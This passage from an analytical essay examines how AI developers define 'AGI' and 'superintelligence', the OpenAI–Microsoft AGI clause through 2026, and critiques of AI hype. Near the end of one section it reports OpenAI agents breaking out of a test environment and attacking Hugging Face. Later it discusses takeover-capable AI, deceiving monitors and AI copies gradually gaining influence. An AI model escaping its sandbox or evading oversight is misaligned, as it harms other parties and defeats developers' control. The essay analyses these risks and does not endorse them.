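The clause may also have affected OpenAI's research. In 2025 Wired reported on an unpublished OpenAI paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which set out stages of AI progress much like the scale OpenAI had shown its employees in July 2024. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025) recounts that the paper seemed close to publication in late 2024. OpenAI had hired a copy editor and was producing images for a blog post. Several anonymous sources told Wired that people inside OpenAI had cited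 the Microsoft partnership as one reason to hold the paper back. The sources said the paper's specific claims about future capabilities could make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI. For instance, if OpenAI had published requirements for each level, Microsoft could have pointed to any that a supposed AGI didn't meet.

An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had held the ideas back to protect the partnership, and another source said that the paper did not meet technical standards. Concern for the partnership and the paper's quality could both have played a part. The incentive the sources described was real, since a vague definition gave OpenAI more freedom to declare AGI than a precise one.

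### The dispute in 2025

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm so that it could eventually sell shares to the public. Microsoft used its veto as leverage to try to remove the AGI clause. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had considered whether an AI coding agent could justify invoking the clause. A coding agent is an unlikely candidate for a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, so the report helps explain why Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration.

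The chief executives also disagreed in public. Altman suggested that AGI was near. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that claiming AGI as a milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10% a year. Each man's view suited his company, since OpenAI gained from a low threshold for AGI and Microsoft from a high one, though that doesn't show that either was insincere. As a compromise, the companies discussed replacing AGI in the contract with artificial superintelligence, which would have raised the threshold but still required a definition.

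### The expert panel

On 28 October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) summarised on its website. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. The panel could not declare AGI on its own, so OpenAI could still delay the process indefinitely.

Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and these now covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Several other things still depended on AGI:

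- Microsoft's rights would be exclusive until then. So would the arrangement under which OpenAI offered its API, the service that lets other companies build on its models, only through Microsoft's Azure cloud.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. At the reported rate of 20%, this meant $2 billion for every $10 billion that OpenAI took in.
- Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
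- Microsoft could now pursue AGI itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, though these were well above what leading models then used.

Microsoft also ended up with about 27% of OpenAI's restructured company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* criticised the panel because the companies had published no definition of AGI, no criteria for the panel to use and no names of members. The definition later became public, but a panel with only the 2019 wording would have had to invent most of its own test.

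### What changed in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion, with Amazon as a major investor. OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement the same day saying that their own deal had not changed. Microsoft confirmed that its licence was still exclusive and that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, "remains the same".

This lasted two months, until the companies amended their agreement again on 27 April. Amazon's cloud business competes with Azure, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon, though it took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm. The amended terms that Microsoft (2026) published do not mention AGI. Under them, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total.

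| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board, with a method that Microsoft approves for the profit test | OpenAI, then the expert panel | No process in the published terms |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Pre-AGI technology only | Through 2032, and exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, but not exclusive |
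| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Pre-AGI technology only | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Where OpenAI can sell its API | Azure | Azure until AGI | Any cloud |

Willison and Directions on Microsoft both took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. This is probably right, but the companies published only a summary of the contract. The summary omits the October 2025 terms on research methods and computing power, so AGI may still matter for those two terms.

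OpenAI and Microsoft may not have amended their agreement again after April. Malik (2026) reported on 28 July, in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, that the companies had revised their partnership "again". But the main change he describes is the loss of Microsoft's exclusive access, which the April agreement had already ended, so he was probably describing that agreement.

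The Information reported that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could also depend on whether OpenAI achieved AGI or went public (The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*). Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, so any such condition is no longer delaying payment.

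As of October 2026, no payment or licence is publicly known to depend on AGI. Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but this had no known effect on what Microsoft could use or what OpenAI owed. A year earlier, a formal declaration by the board could have put Microsoft's access to new models in doubt.

### Whether the clause was a sensible safeguard

The clause was an odd commercial term, meant to stop a single profit-driven company from controlling a technology that might change the world. OpenAI's mission was about AGI, so selling Microsoft permanent rights to everything it ever built would have given away what it existed to protect. The clause let OpenAI raise money by selling rights only to what it built before AGI. Microsoft knew about this limit when it invested. In 2023 the finance columnist Matt Levine joked that the arrangement might end with the nonprofit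 paying investors their capped return, saying goodbye and running a superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, which is roughly what the terms allowed.

There were also reasons to leave the definition vague. Nobody in 2019 could have written a good test for a technology that did not exist, and a board could consider things that a fixed test would miss.

The clause depended on OpenAI's board to judge impartially whether the company had built AGI. But the board had a lot to gain from declaring AGI, because OpenAI earned billions from its models and a declaration could have freed it to sell the best ones without Microsoft. The board also had reasons not to declare AGI when it should, since OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power and needed its consent to restructure. An outside panel would have been a better judge, and the companies could have set one up in 2019. But the 2025 agreement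 that introduced a panel also gave Microsoft rights to models built after AGI, so the panel would mostly have settled questions about money and exclusivity rather than protected OpenAI's mission.

OpenAI and Microsoft kept replacing the definition of AGI with terms that were easier to check. They added a profit figure to a description of what AI could do, then brought in a panel, and finally settled on dates and a cap. Other companies that tie payments to AGI will probably face the same pressure, because each side benefits from arguing for the reading that pays it more. A fixed date such as 2032 leaves little to argue about, but it doesn't depend on what the technology can do. Microsoft will have a licence to a system OpenAI builds in 2028 whether it is a slightly better chatbot or outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

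## Why developers prefer one word to another

Most developers have given their own reasons for the words they use. OpenAI has changed its wording most often, and its reasons have not always been consistent. Until April 2026, its contract with Microsoft also gave it a reason to be careful with the word "AGI". The contract does not explain why Anthropic's chief executive avoids the word, or why Meta and Microsoft now talk about superintelligence.

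### OpenAI

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post written before OpenAI existed, Altman used the phrase "superhuman machine intelligence". He explained in a footnote that he preferred "machine" because "artificial" seems to imply that the intelligence is not real or not very good. He called the development of such intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought a machine might wipe people out without being evil, because they were in the way of some unrelated goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands.

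The 2018 Charter uses "AGI" instead and defines it by paid work. Fletcher and Khan call developers' definitions "political instruments" because they direct attention towards some abilities and away from others. The Charter's definition directs attention towards economic output, whereas Altman's 2015 phrase emphasised a machine that people could not match.

OpenAI returned to stronger language in May 2023. *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, describes superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". They proposed an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. They wanted companies and open-source projects below that level to be free of licences and audits. They thought the risks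 of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies, and that applying the same standards to weaker systems would "water down" the focus on the dangerous ones.

The word "superintelligence" separated the systems that needed strict rules from the ones OpenAI was selling. That suited OpenAI, but the reasoning is sound if the dangers really are so different. But the dividing line was less clear than the definition suggests. OpenAI expected systems within ten years that would exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Many people would call a system that meets the first condition an AGI.

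OpenAI gave its clearest reason for choosing between the two words in July 2023, when it set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence. A footnote in *Introducing Superalignment* says that the company focused on superintelligence rather than AGI "to stress a much higher capability level". OpenAI did not know how fast the technology would develop, so it aimed for the harder target. The choice mattered to the research because OpenAI's main way of training models to behave well relied on people judging what the models did, and people cannot reliably judge a system much smarter than they are. A method that worked on a human-level system might therefore fail on its successors. OpenAI planned to build a "roughly human-level" automated researcher, something close to AGI, to help with the problem of controlling superintelligence.

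By the end of 2024, Altman was playing down the importance of AGI. He told the New York Times' DealBook Summit that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". According to Alex Heath of The Verge, he added that many of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had raised "don't come at the AGI moment". He expected the world to go on in mostly the same way, and TIME quotes him as saying that "a long continuation" would then lead from AGI to superintelligence.

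In January 2025 Altman gave another reason, that AGI had "become a very sloppy term". He said you could find people who would call each of OpenAI's five stages AGI, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold*. In *Reflections*, published the same month, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was starting to aim beyond it, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", a phrase he did not explain. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June, he described OpenAI as above all "a superintelligence research company" and mentioned AGI only in passing.

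In August 2025 Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because companies and individuals used so many definitions, according to Newsio (2025). But OpenAI kept the term in its mission. *Ten years* (2025), which Altman wrote for OpenAI's anniversary that December, says that the mission is to ensure AGI benefits all of humanity and that OpenAI is almost certain to build superintelligence within another ten years.

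On the Big Technology Podcast, Altman proposed agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and moving on to superintelligence. In remarks quoted by Windows Central, he suggested defining superintelligence as a system that could do a better job than any person as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory. He also said that "we never defined" AGI and that this had been a mistake. That claim is hard to accept because OpenAI, which he heads, defines AGI in its Charter, although not precisely enough to settle whether a system meets the definition.

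Sam Altman was unsure whether AGI had arrived. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but a few days later said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes him as saying that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs.

Altman went further in July 2026, saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that for the first time in over a decade he was thinking about what came after superintelligence (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). In October, after the US government had adopted the term "Super Intelligence", he said that it described today's systems more accurately than "artificial intelligence", but that he would not rename OpenAI, according to the Russian news report *Альтман отказался переименовывать OpenAI в OpenSI*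 (2026).

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published a post that treats superintelligence as a matter of degree. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they proposed limiting how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, with limits that could loosen over time, and requiring developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes these as limits for AI labs to agree on. OpenAI's reason, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, is that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

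The 2026 post is closer to Altman's 2015 warning than to anything he wrote in early 2025. In OpenAI's 2023 texts, "superintelligence" meant a type of system well beyond AGI, and the question was how to make it safe. The post uses the word for a range instead, and society has to decide how far along it to go.

### Anthropic

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei called "AGI" an imprecise term that had picked up science-fiction baggage and hype. He preferred "powerful AI" or "expert-level science and engineering", and summarised the idea as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He was also put off by AI leaders who talked about the world after AGI as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He thought it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own, or to describe practical technical goals in religious terms.

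Dario Amodei has been blunter about AGI elsewhere, saying he had "always thought of it as a marketing term", Hayden Field reported in The Verge. The remark also appears in the excerpt in Briefly's *AI companies are sick of their favorite buzzword*. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, considers the term outdated but thinks it was once "kind of a useful concept" for asking when AI would be as capable as a human, Tech Newsday reported.

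Amodei kept "powerful AI" for *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), his essay about AI's dangers. In it, he asks how a national security adviser should react if a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, suddenly appeared. He objects to quasi-religious talk about AI's risks as well as its benefits, so he uses the same term whether he is hopeful or worried.

"Powerful AI" has the advantage that almost nobody has a prior idea of what it means, so readers have to look at Amodei's list of abilities to find out. But people who don't look at the list will underestimate what he is describing, because plenty of them would already call a 2023 chatbot powerful. The system he describes is far more capable, and millions of copies of it working together would come close to what others call superintelligence. His phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" is vivid,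 but it sounds at least as much like science fiction as "AGI" does.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has mostly kept to "AGI", the name that Legg suggested. Its 2025 definition, which Fletcher and Khan quote, is AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". This sets a lower bar than OpenAI's Charter in one way, since a system only has to equal people, not outperform them. The definition also does not include economic value.

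DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* covers systems up to Exceptional AGI, the fourth of five levels in the company's own grid, but not the fifth, superintelligence. DeepMind's researchers still assumed that AI could surpass human abilities, and that progress would be gradual enough for developers to test their safety methods as they went along.

DeepMind's use of "AGI" in its safety plan is the best by any developer, because readers can tell which systems the plan is meant to cover. They can see that it is not meant to cover a system smarter than every human. But people who see only the title may think the plan covers all advanced AI, including the systems that worry them most.

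Jeff Dean, chief scientist at DeepMind's parent company, Google, has said that he tends "to steer away from AGI conversations", according to the copy of Field's article on Digitpatrox.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Safe Superintelligence

The first company to put "superintelligence" in its name was Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. SSI calls itself a "straight-shot" laboratory because it intends to build a safe superintelligence without being distracted by releasing other products first. "AGI" would have been the wrong word because the company's only goal is to build something beyond it. The word "safe" is a promise, since no one knows how to guarantee that a superintelligence would be safe.

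Meta followed a year later. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had earlier said the company was committed to "building full general intelligence". He switched to "superintelligence" in 2025, after setbacks with Meta's Llama models, and hired Daniel Gross, SSI's former chief executive. Siegler, who writes about the technology industry, thinks Meta did not want to appear to be joining a race that others were already winning, so it changed its stated goal to a "splinter term", personal superintelligence. Zuckerberg's own explanation, which could also be true, was about who would direct the technology. In a July 2025 letter, he contrasted Meta's plan to give everyone a superintelligence for their own goals with the view that it should be directed centrally to automate all valuable work.

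Microsoft's term is "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, introduced it in November 2025, the month after a new contract with OpenAI freed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself. He used it for very advanced AI that serves people within limits, often by working on particular problems such as medical diagnosis, rather than an unbounded, highly autonomous system. He was therefore applying "superintelligence" to something narrower than Bostrom did. Bostrom's definition would exclude a system that only diagnosed diseases, however well, because it requires a superintelligence to exceed people in virtually all domains.

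Amazon chose a different term, "useful general intelligence". The word "useful" seems aimed at customers who want an AI to do particular jobs and don't care whether it counts as AGI.

The words "personal", "humanist" and "useful" show more about what each company wants to be known for than about what it is building. They describe who the system is for or what it is good for, but not how capable it is, which is the main thing "AGI" and "superintelligence" were coined to describe. A personal superintelligence could be a slightly better phone assistant or an adviser that outperforms every living expert.

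### The move away from "AGI" in 2025

The change in wording was obvious by the summer of 2025. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, recalls OpenAI's earlier enthusiasm for the term. Its head of sales had called her team "AGI Sherpas", and Sutskever had led researchers in chants of "Feel the AGI!" By August, Altman was saying that the term was not very useful, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng and David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, had called AGI overhyped. According to Digitpatrox, Nadella said that the industry was getting ahead of itself with "all this AGI hype", and that he did not expect AGI as Microsoft's contract defined it to arrive anytime soon.

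Goldman thinks one of the biggest causes was GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month and which improved only slightly when many people had expected a breakthrough. That may explain why so many people changed their tone at once, but it cannot be the whole reason, because Altman had called AGI a sloppy term seven months earlier and Amodei had rejected the term in 2024, when the hype was still growing.

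Some investors and executives welcomed a turn towards practical products. Shay Boloor, a market strategist, told Goldman that the shift was "very healthy" because markets reward execution. But Meta and Microsoft both replaced "AGI" with "superintelligence", which traditionally means something far more capable. This also does not fit the idea that companies had become more modest. Field thought the new names meant essentially the same thing as "AGI". That is roughly right about how companies used them in marketing, though a company that aims for Bostrom's superintelligence has a much bigger goal than one that aims to match an average office worker.

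Nor did the retreat last. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with talk of an "AGI era".

### The case for saying "AGI"

One reason to talk about AGI rather than superintelligence is that AGI, by definition, comes first, and people planning for a new technology usually need to prepare for the next stage. A school deciding what to teach, or a company deciding whom to hire, may face AI that matches a good employee well before it faces AI that outthinks everyone.

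The case for using the term "AGI" was stronger ten years ago than it is now. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes AGI as a fuzzy cloud of ideas. The term pointed in a useful direction when all real systems were far outside the cloud. Toner argues that the best systems are now inside it, because they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so people who hear "AGI" imagine completely different things. She dates the problem to 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If she is right, "AGI" is no longer a good word for what comes next unless the speaker defines it.

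AGI is also easier than superintelligence to compare with people. A researcher can give a model and a group of skilled adults the same tasks and count how many each gets right. This is of little use for a system that beats everyone at everything, because if two such systems both get full marks, the test cannot show which is smarter or by how much. The people marking the answers may also not understand them.

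But a system's work can be hard to check even before superintelligence. A mathematician may struggle to check a long proof from a system that is only as good as her best colleague. Superintelligence could also be measured. Altman's candidate definition compares a system with the best person at running a country or company, though it is hard to imagine a trial. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity can rank models without a human marker, but someone would still have to work out what score would show that a model is smarter than people. OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations, NDTV Profit reports.

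Some people may prefer "AGI" because it sounds less alarming than "superintelligence". That is an advantage if the alarm would be groundless, since frightened people may make bad decisions about useful tools. But OpenAI itself wrote in 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, so a company that intends to build it should not choose its words to keep people calm. "Superintelligence" may not always be the more frightening word, either, since Meta uses it to advertise something it hopes everyone will want.

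Another argument is that "superintelligence" implies that people will lose control. Bostrom's definition does not include this, but his book about how such a mind might escape control made the term famous, and many readers associate it with loss of control. "AGI" makes it easier to discuss jobs, education or military power without first settling whether the machines will take over.

The risk is that people then assume AGI is controllable. An AI could cause a loss of control without being smarter than everyone, just as people have seized countries without being the cleverest people in them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the agents were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and that OpenAI could shut them down. The incident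 shows that systems can get past their developer's barriers long before they become superintelligent.

### The case for saying "superintelligence"

The simplest argument against the term "AGI" is that it understates what several companies are trying to do. SSI exists only to build superintelligence, Meta has named a division after it, and Altman has said that building it is OpenAI's main business. Someone who reads only OpenAI's mission statement could think the company will be finished once it has built AI that does most paid work better than people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that some companies are explicitly aiming for systems "smarter than any human", and that this is dangerous "whatever you call this".

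This argument is convincing for those three companies. It is weaker for Google DeepMind, which says in its safety paper that the paper covers AI only up to Exceptional AGI and that the company expects AI to go further. It is also weaker for Anthropic, which uses neither word but lists abilities well above a typical person's. A developer can avoid the problem by using "AGI" for the nearer system and adding that it also intends to build a superintelligence.

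Critics also worry that talking only about AGI leaves out the most dangerous stage. Altman's 2024 remark that most of the serious safety concerns come after the AGI moment supports this worry. OpenAI built its superalignment team on the same idea, that methods which work on a human-level system may not work on a much smarter one.

This omission matters more if the gap between AGI and superintelligence is short. If AGI arrived in 2028 and superintelligence ten years later, governments and researchers would have time to study the first before dealing with the second, and could reasonably discuss them separately. If superintelligence came only six months after AGI, because AGI had taken over AI research, almost all the preparation would have to happen before AGI. AGI would then be the milestone to watch, but people would need to know that superintelligence would soon follow. Altman's "long continuation"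 assumes the longer gap, and he gave little argument for it. In his June 2025 essay, he suggested that AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year or even a month, which points to a shorter gap.

Which stage of AI development is most dangerous also depends on the risk being considered. A model that is bad at most jobs but excellent at biology could help someone make a weapon before anyone has built AGI. The word "superintelligence" can distract from such risks, and "AGI" can distract from later ones. For example, in its 2023 governance proposal, OpenAI reserved licences and audits for future systems and said society's existing approaches seemed appropriate for the systems then in use, but three years later its agents attacked another company's platform.

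The last complaint is that "AGI" misleads lawmakers. Legislators who hear that a company is building AI that matches human ability may picture a competent assistant and write rules about unemployment and training. If they heard that it could far exceed every human in virtually all domains, they might ask who would control it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Goldman that Altman was trying to avoid regulation when he called AGI a useless term. He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug.

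There is some evidence that people who follow the subject confuse the two terms. Two days after OpenAI described superintelligence as dramatically more capable than AGI, DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023) said superintelligence was "also known as" AGI. If a specialist news site can read the definition and still treat the two as the same, a busy legislator could easily do so too. But this is not evidence that the confusion weakened any particular law, and it would arise whichever word the companies used. Tegmark's account of Altman's motives is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international inspectorate and its 2026 proposal for limits on superintelligence, though proposing rules for future systems is easier than accepting them for current ones.

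On balance, "superintelligence" is the more accurate word for what OpenAI, Meta and SSI say they ultimately want to build, while "AGI" is better for the nearer systems that DeepMind's safety paper covers. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, says AGI is about breadth, which is different from how far a system exceeds people. Readers lose that distinction if writers use one word for both, or use "superintelligence" for systems that are only slightly better than people or better at only a few things.

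### The dilution of "superintelligence"

This second kind of misuse has become common. Daniel Saks, who runs an AI company, told Goldman that the future lies in models with "superhuman performance in particular fields", which Goldman describes as part of a shift towards "domain-specific 'superintelligences'". By that standard, the chess computer Deep Blue was a superintelligence in 1997. The table shows how much the meaning now varies.

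| Use of "superintelligence" | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's definition | Greatly exceed people in virtually all domains |
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Do a wide range of tasks better than any person |
| Altman's candidate definition | Do a better job than any person at running a country, a major company or a very large laboratory |
| Domain-specific "superintelligence" | Exceed people in one field |
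| Altman's remarks in October 2026 | Have the abilities of today's systems |

The weaker uses of "superintelligence" make it hard to discuss the stronger kind of system. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. This is a serious commitment about a future system if the word is used in Bostrom's sense. But if it already describes today's systems, as Altman had suggested the month before, OpenAI has built superintelligence and the commitment can only be about how much further to go. The weaker uses are still not dishonest in themselves, since "super" can mean "slightly above" and a system that beats every doctor at diagnosis deserves an impressive name.

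"AGI" has had similar trouble. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has shifted. When a word attracts investors and readers, people tend to start using it for products that are already available. Those who needed "AGI" to mean something more than a good chatbot could switch to "superintelligence", but they will need another word if its meaning shifts too.

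Some people who worry about AI takeover have therefore started to say "overwhelming superintelligence". They mean an AI so much smarter than humanity as a whole that it could out-plan everyone trying to stop it. They distinguish it from a moderate superintelligence, which is smarter than any one person but might still be controlled by people working together and limiting what it can do. The extra word is deliberately awkward. Companies are unlikely to advertise an "overwhelming superintelligence", so the phrase may keep its meaning for longer.

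Others in the same discussions object to giving up the original word so easily. Bostrom's definition, which is more than a decade old, already excludes chess computers and AI systems that excel at programming but can't sustain work on a long project. If people abandon a term each time someone misuses it, they will have to keep inventing new ones, and outsiders will find their writing harder to follow.

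"Overwhelming" is also a problematic term because whether an AI can overwhelm people depends on their defences as well as its intelligence. The same system might be able to take over a world with poor computer security but fail in one that had prepared for it. The term also leaves out a less capable AI that could quickly build an overwhelming one. "Takeover-capable AI" would address both problems because it names the danger directly and does not require the AI to be a superintelligence. It is a better name for the risk, though it would be a poor one for a research goal. Nobody could safely run a full test of whether an AI can take over, so a developer would have to rely on simulations and on tests of separate skills, such as hacking or deceiving the people who monitor the system.

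Moderate superintelligence could still be dangerous. A company might run millions of copies, each closely supervised and no threat by itself, and gradually let them make more of its decisions. Over time the copies could gain a great deal of influence without the company breaking a promise never to build overwhelming superintelligence.

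## Whether talk of superhuman AI serves the companies, and how it affects the public

Some critics argue that talking about superhuman machines brings AI companies money and influence, even when the talk takes the form of a warning. An executive who says that his product could wipe out humanity also implies that it will be extraordinarily powerful. These critics think that whether a company talks about superhuman machines at all matters more than whether it calls them "AGI" or "superintelligence".

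### What the critics claim

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, try to calm a long quarrel between researchers who study the harms AI already causes and researchers who worry about human extinction. They list ways in which talk of extinction benefits technology companies, and other critics say much the same about talk of AGI. The main claims are that such talk:

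- attracts investment and raises valuations, because it suggests that the technology will be enormously powerful
- gives companies authority over policy, because legislators who fear an extreme danger will turn to the few companies that seem to understand it
- makes the project seem inevitable, so that people discuss how to prepare for AGI and not whether anyone should build it
- draws attention away from present problems, such as biased decisions, surveillance and disputes over copyright.

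Bristow and colleagues add that the talk helps companies recruit by making the work sound important, and helps news outlets attract readers. They also point out that academics who sincerely fear extinction may promote the companies' interests without meaning to. The critics' claims are therefore mostly about the effects of the talk, and showing that a warning is honest, or even correct, does not refute them.

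The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes all four claims in its chapter on AGI. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because almost any harm looks acceptable next to a machine that might solve everything. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about the damage data centres do to the climate. He argued that people are not set up to cooperate on climate change, so the best hope is to build AI that can solve it. AI Now also thinks talk of AGI takes authority away from people who know a particular job. If AGI will soon transform all work, a nurse's view of how her hospital should use AI seems to count for less than an engineer's.

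AI Now asserts that the promise of AGI sustains investment, but does not test this. The best example it cites is Safe Superintelligence, a company that was already worth $30 billion in March 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal. The company had no product to sell, so investors may have been paying for the reputation of its co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, as much as for the goal of building superintelligence.

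The chapter's historical example supports its case less well. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, an ambitious AI programme that AI Now describes as a failure. This shows that governments can waste money on big promises about AI. But the programme came before the term "AGI" was in use, and the government funded it because of hopes for new weapons and fear of Japanese competition, without the vocabulary that AI Now is criticising.

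AI Now also cites a survey of nearly 500 researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey was a good reason to doubt the companies' confidence when it came out in March 2025, but it is a weaker one now because it predates GPT-6 Astra and the other models of 2026.

### Four rhetorical operations in two essays

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays about the future by AI chief executives, both from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett treats both as attempts to create a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared picture of a desirable future that technology will supposedly bring about. Scholars first used the idea to study governments, such as the American one that promoted nuclear power with its "Atoms for Peace" programme. Barkett worries that companies now promote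 such pictures without having to answer to voters.

Barkett finds four operations in both essays:

- Self-exemption. The writer criticises grand talk about AI and then engages in it. Amodei complains about leaders who sound like prophets, but goes on to predict a doubled human lifespan and cures for most mental illness.
- Teleological naturalization. The writer presents AGI as the next step in history, not as the result of decisions by companies and investors. Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an "Intelligence Age", and reduces years of expensive research to three words, "deep learning worked".
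- Qualified acknowledgment. The writer admits a risk but doesn't let it change the conclusion. Altman concedes that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", and in the same sentence says that the upside is tremendous.
- Implicit indispensability. The writer describes a future that seems to require his company, without mentioning its competitors, revenue or investors. Amodei names Anthropic only twice.

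A close reading like this can establish what is in a text, such as whether Altman mentions his competitors, and anyone can check the result against the essays. It can also reveal things a casual reader would miss. Barkett points out, for example, that the phrase "deep learning worked" makes a series of expensive bets sound like a fact of nature.

Some of Barkett's interpretations are open to dispute, though. One passage cited to show that Amodei treats progress as inevitable includes the qualification "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett also argues that self-exemption differs from ordinary caution because it does nothing to narrow the claims that follow. But Amodei discusses five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data, and these do seem to narrow his main prediction. He predicts 50 to 100 years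 of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, rather than the 1,000 years he also considers. It is hard to see how he could have avoided Barkett's criticism in an essay like this, since discussing the problem of hype counts as exempting himself and ignoring it would count as hype.

Barkett concludes more broadly that the pattern comes from the position OpenAI and Anthropic occupy, since two rivals with different cultures would otherwise have written more differently. Two essays are not enough to show this. They came out within weeks of each other, and Barkett accepts that imitation or market pressure could explain part of the similarity. Both essays are also about the benefits of AI, so one would expect them to treat the risks as secondary. A stronger test would include Amodei's later essay about the dangers and essays by scientists who don't run companies. If scientists with nothing to sell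 write the same way, the pattern probably comes from the genre.

Even a careful reading of the essays cannot show how they affected anyone. Barkett is clear about this, and describes the essays as attempts to establish a vision of the future, not as evidence that the attempts succeeded. The paper does not show that any investor paid more, or that any legislator deferred to OpenAI, because of them.

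### Deep hype

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why excitement about AGI has lasted so long. Ordinary hype is about a particular product and fades when it disappoints, whereas "deep hype" is a promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, which is nearly impossible to check now. Meanwhile, investors continue to fund AGI. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, with the stated aim of funding AGI research.

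According to Belsunces Gonçalves, uncertainty keeps deep hype going. Nobody knows exactly what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come or how it will make money. Its consequences for government, the economy, relations between countries, ethics and human survival are also uncertain. This vagueness protects the promise of AGI, because a company that falls short of one idea of AGI can move on to another. It couldn't do that with insulin, which has one clear purpose and plainly fails if it doesn't work.

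The uncertainty also creates business opportunities. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers an identity and finance system for a world transformed by AI. Altman is therefore selling a solution to problems that OpenAI may help cause.

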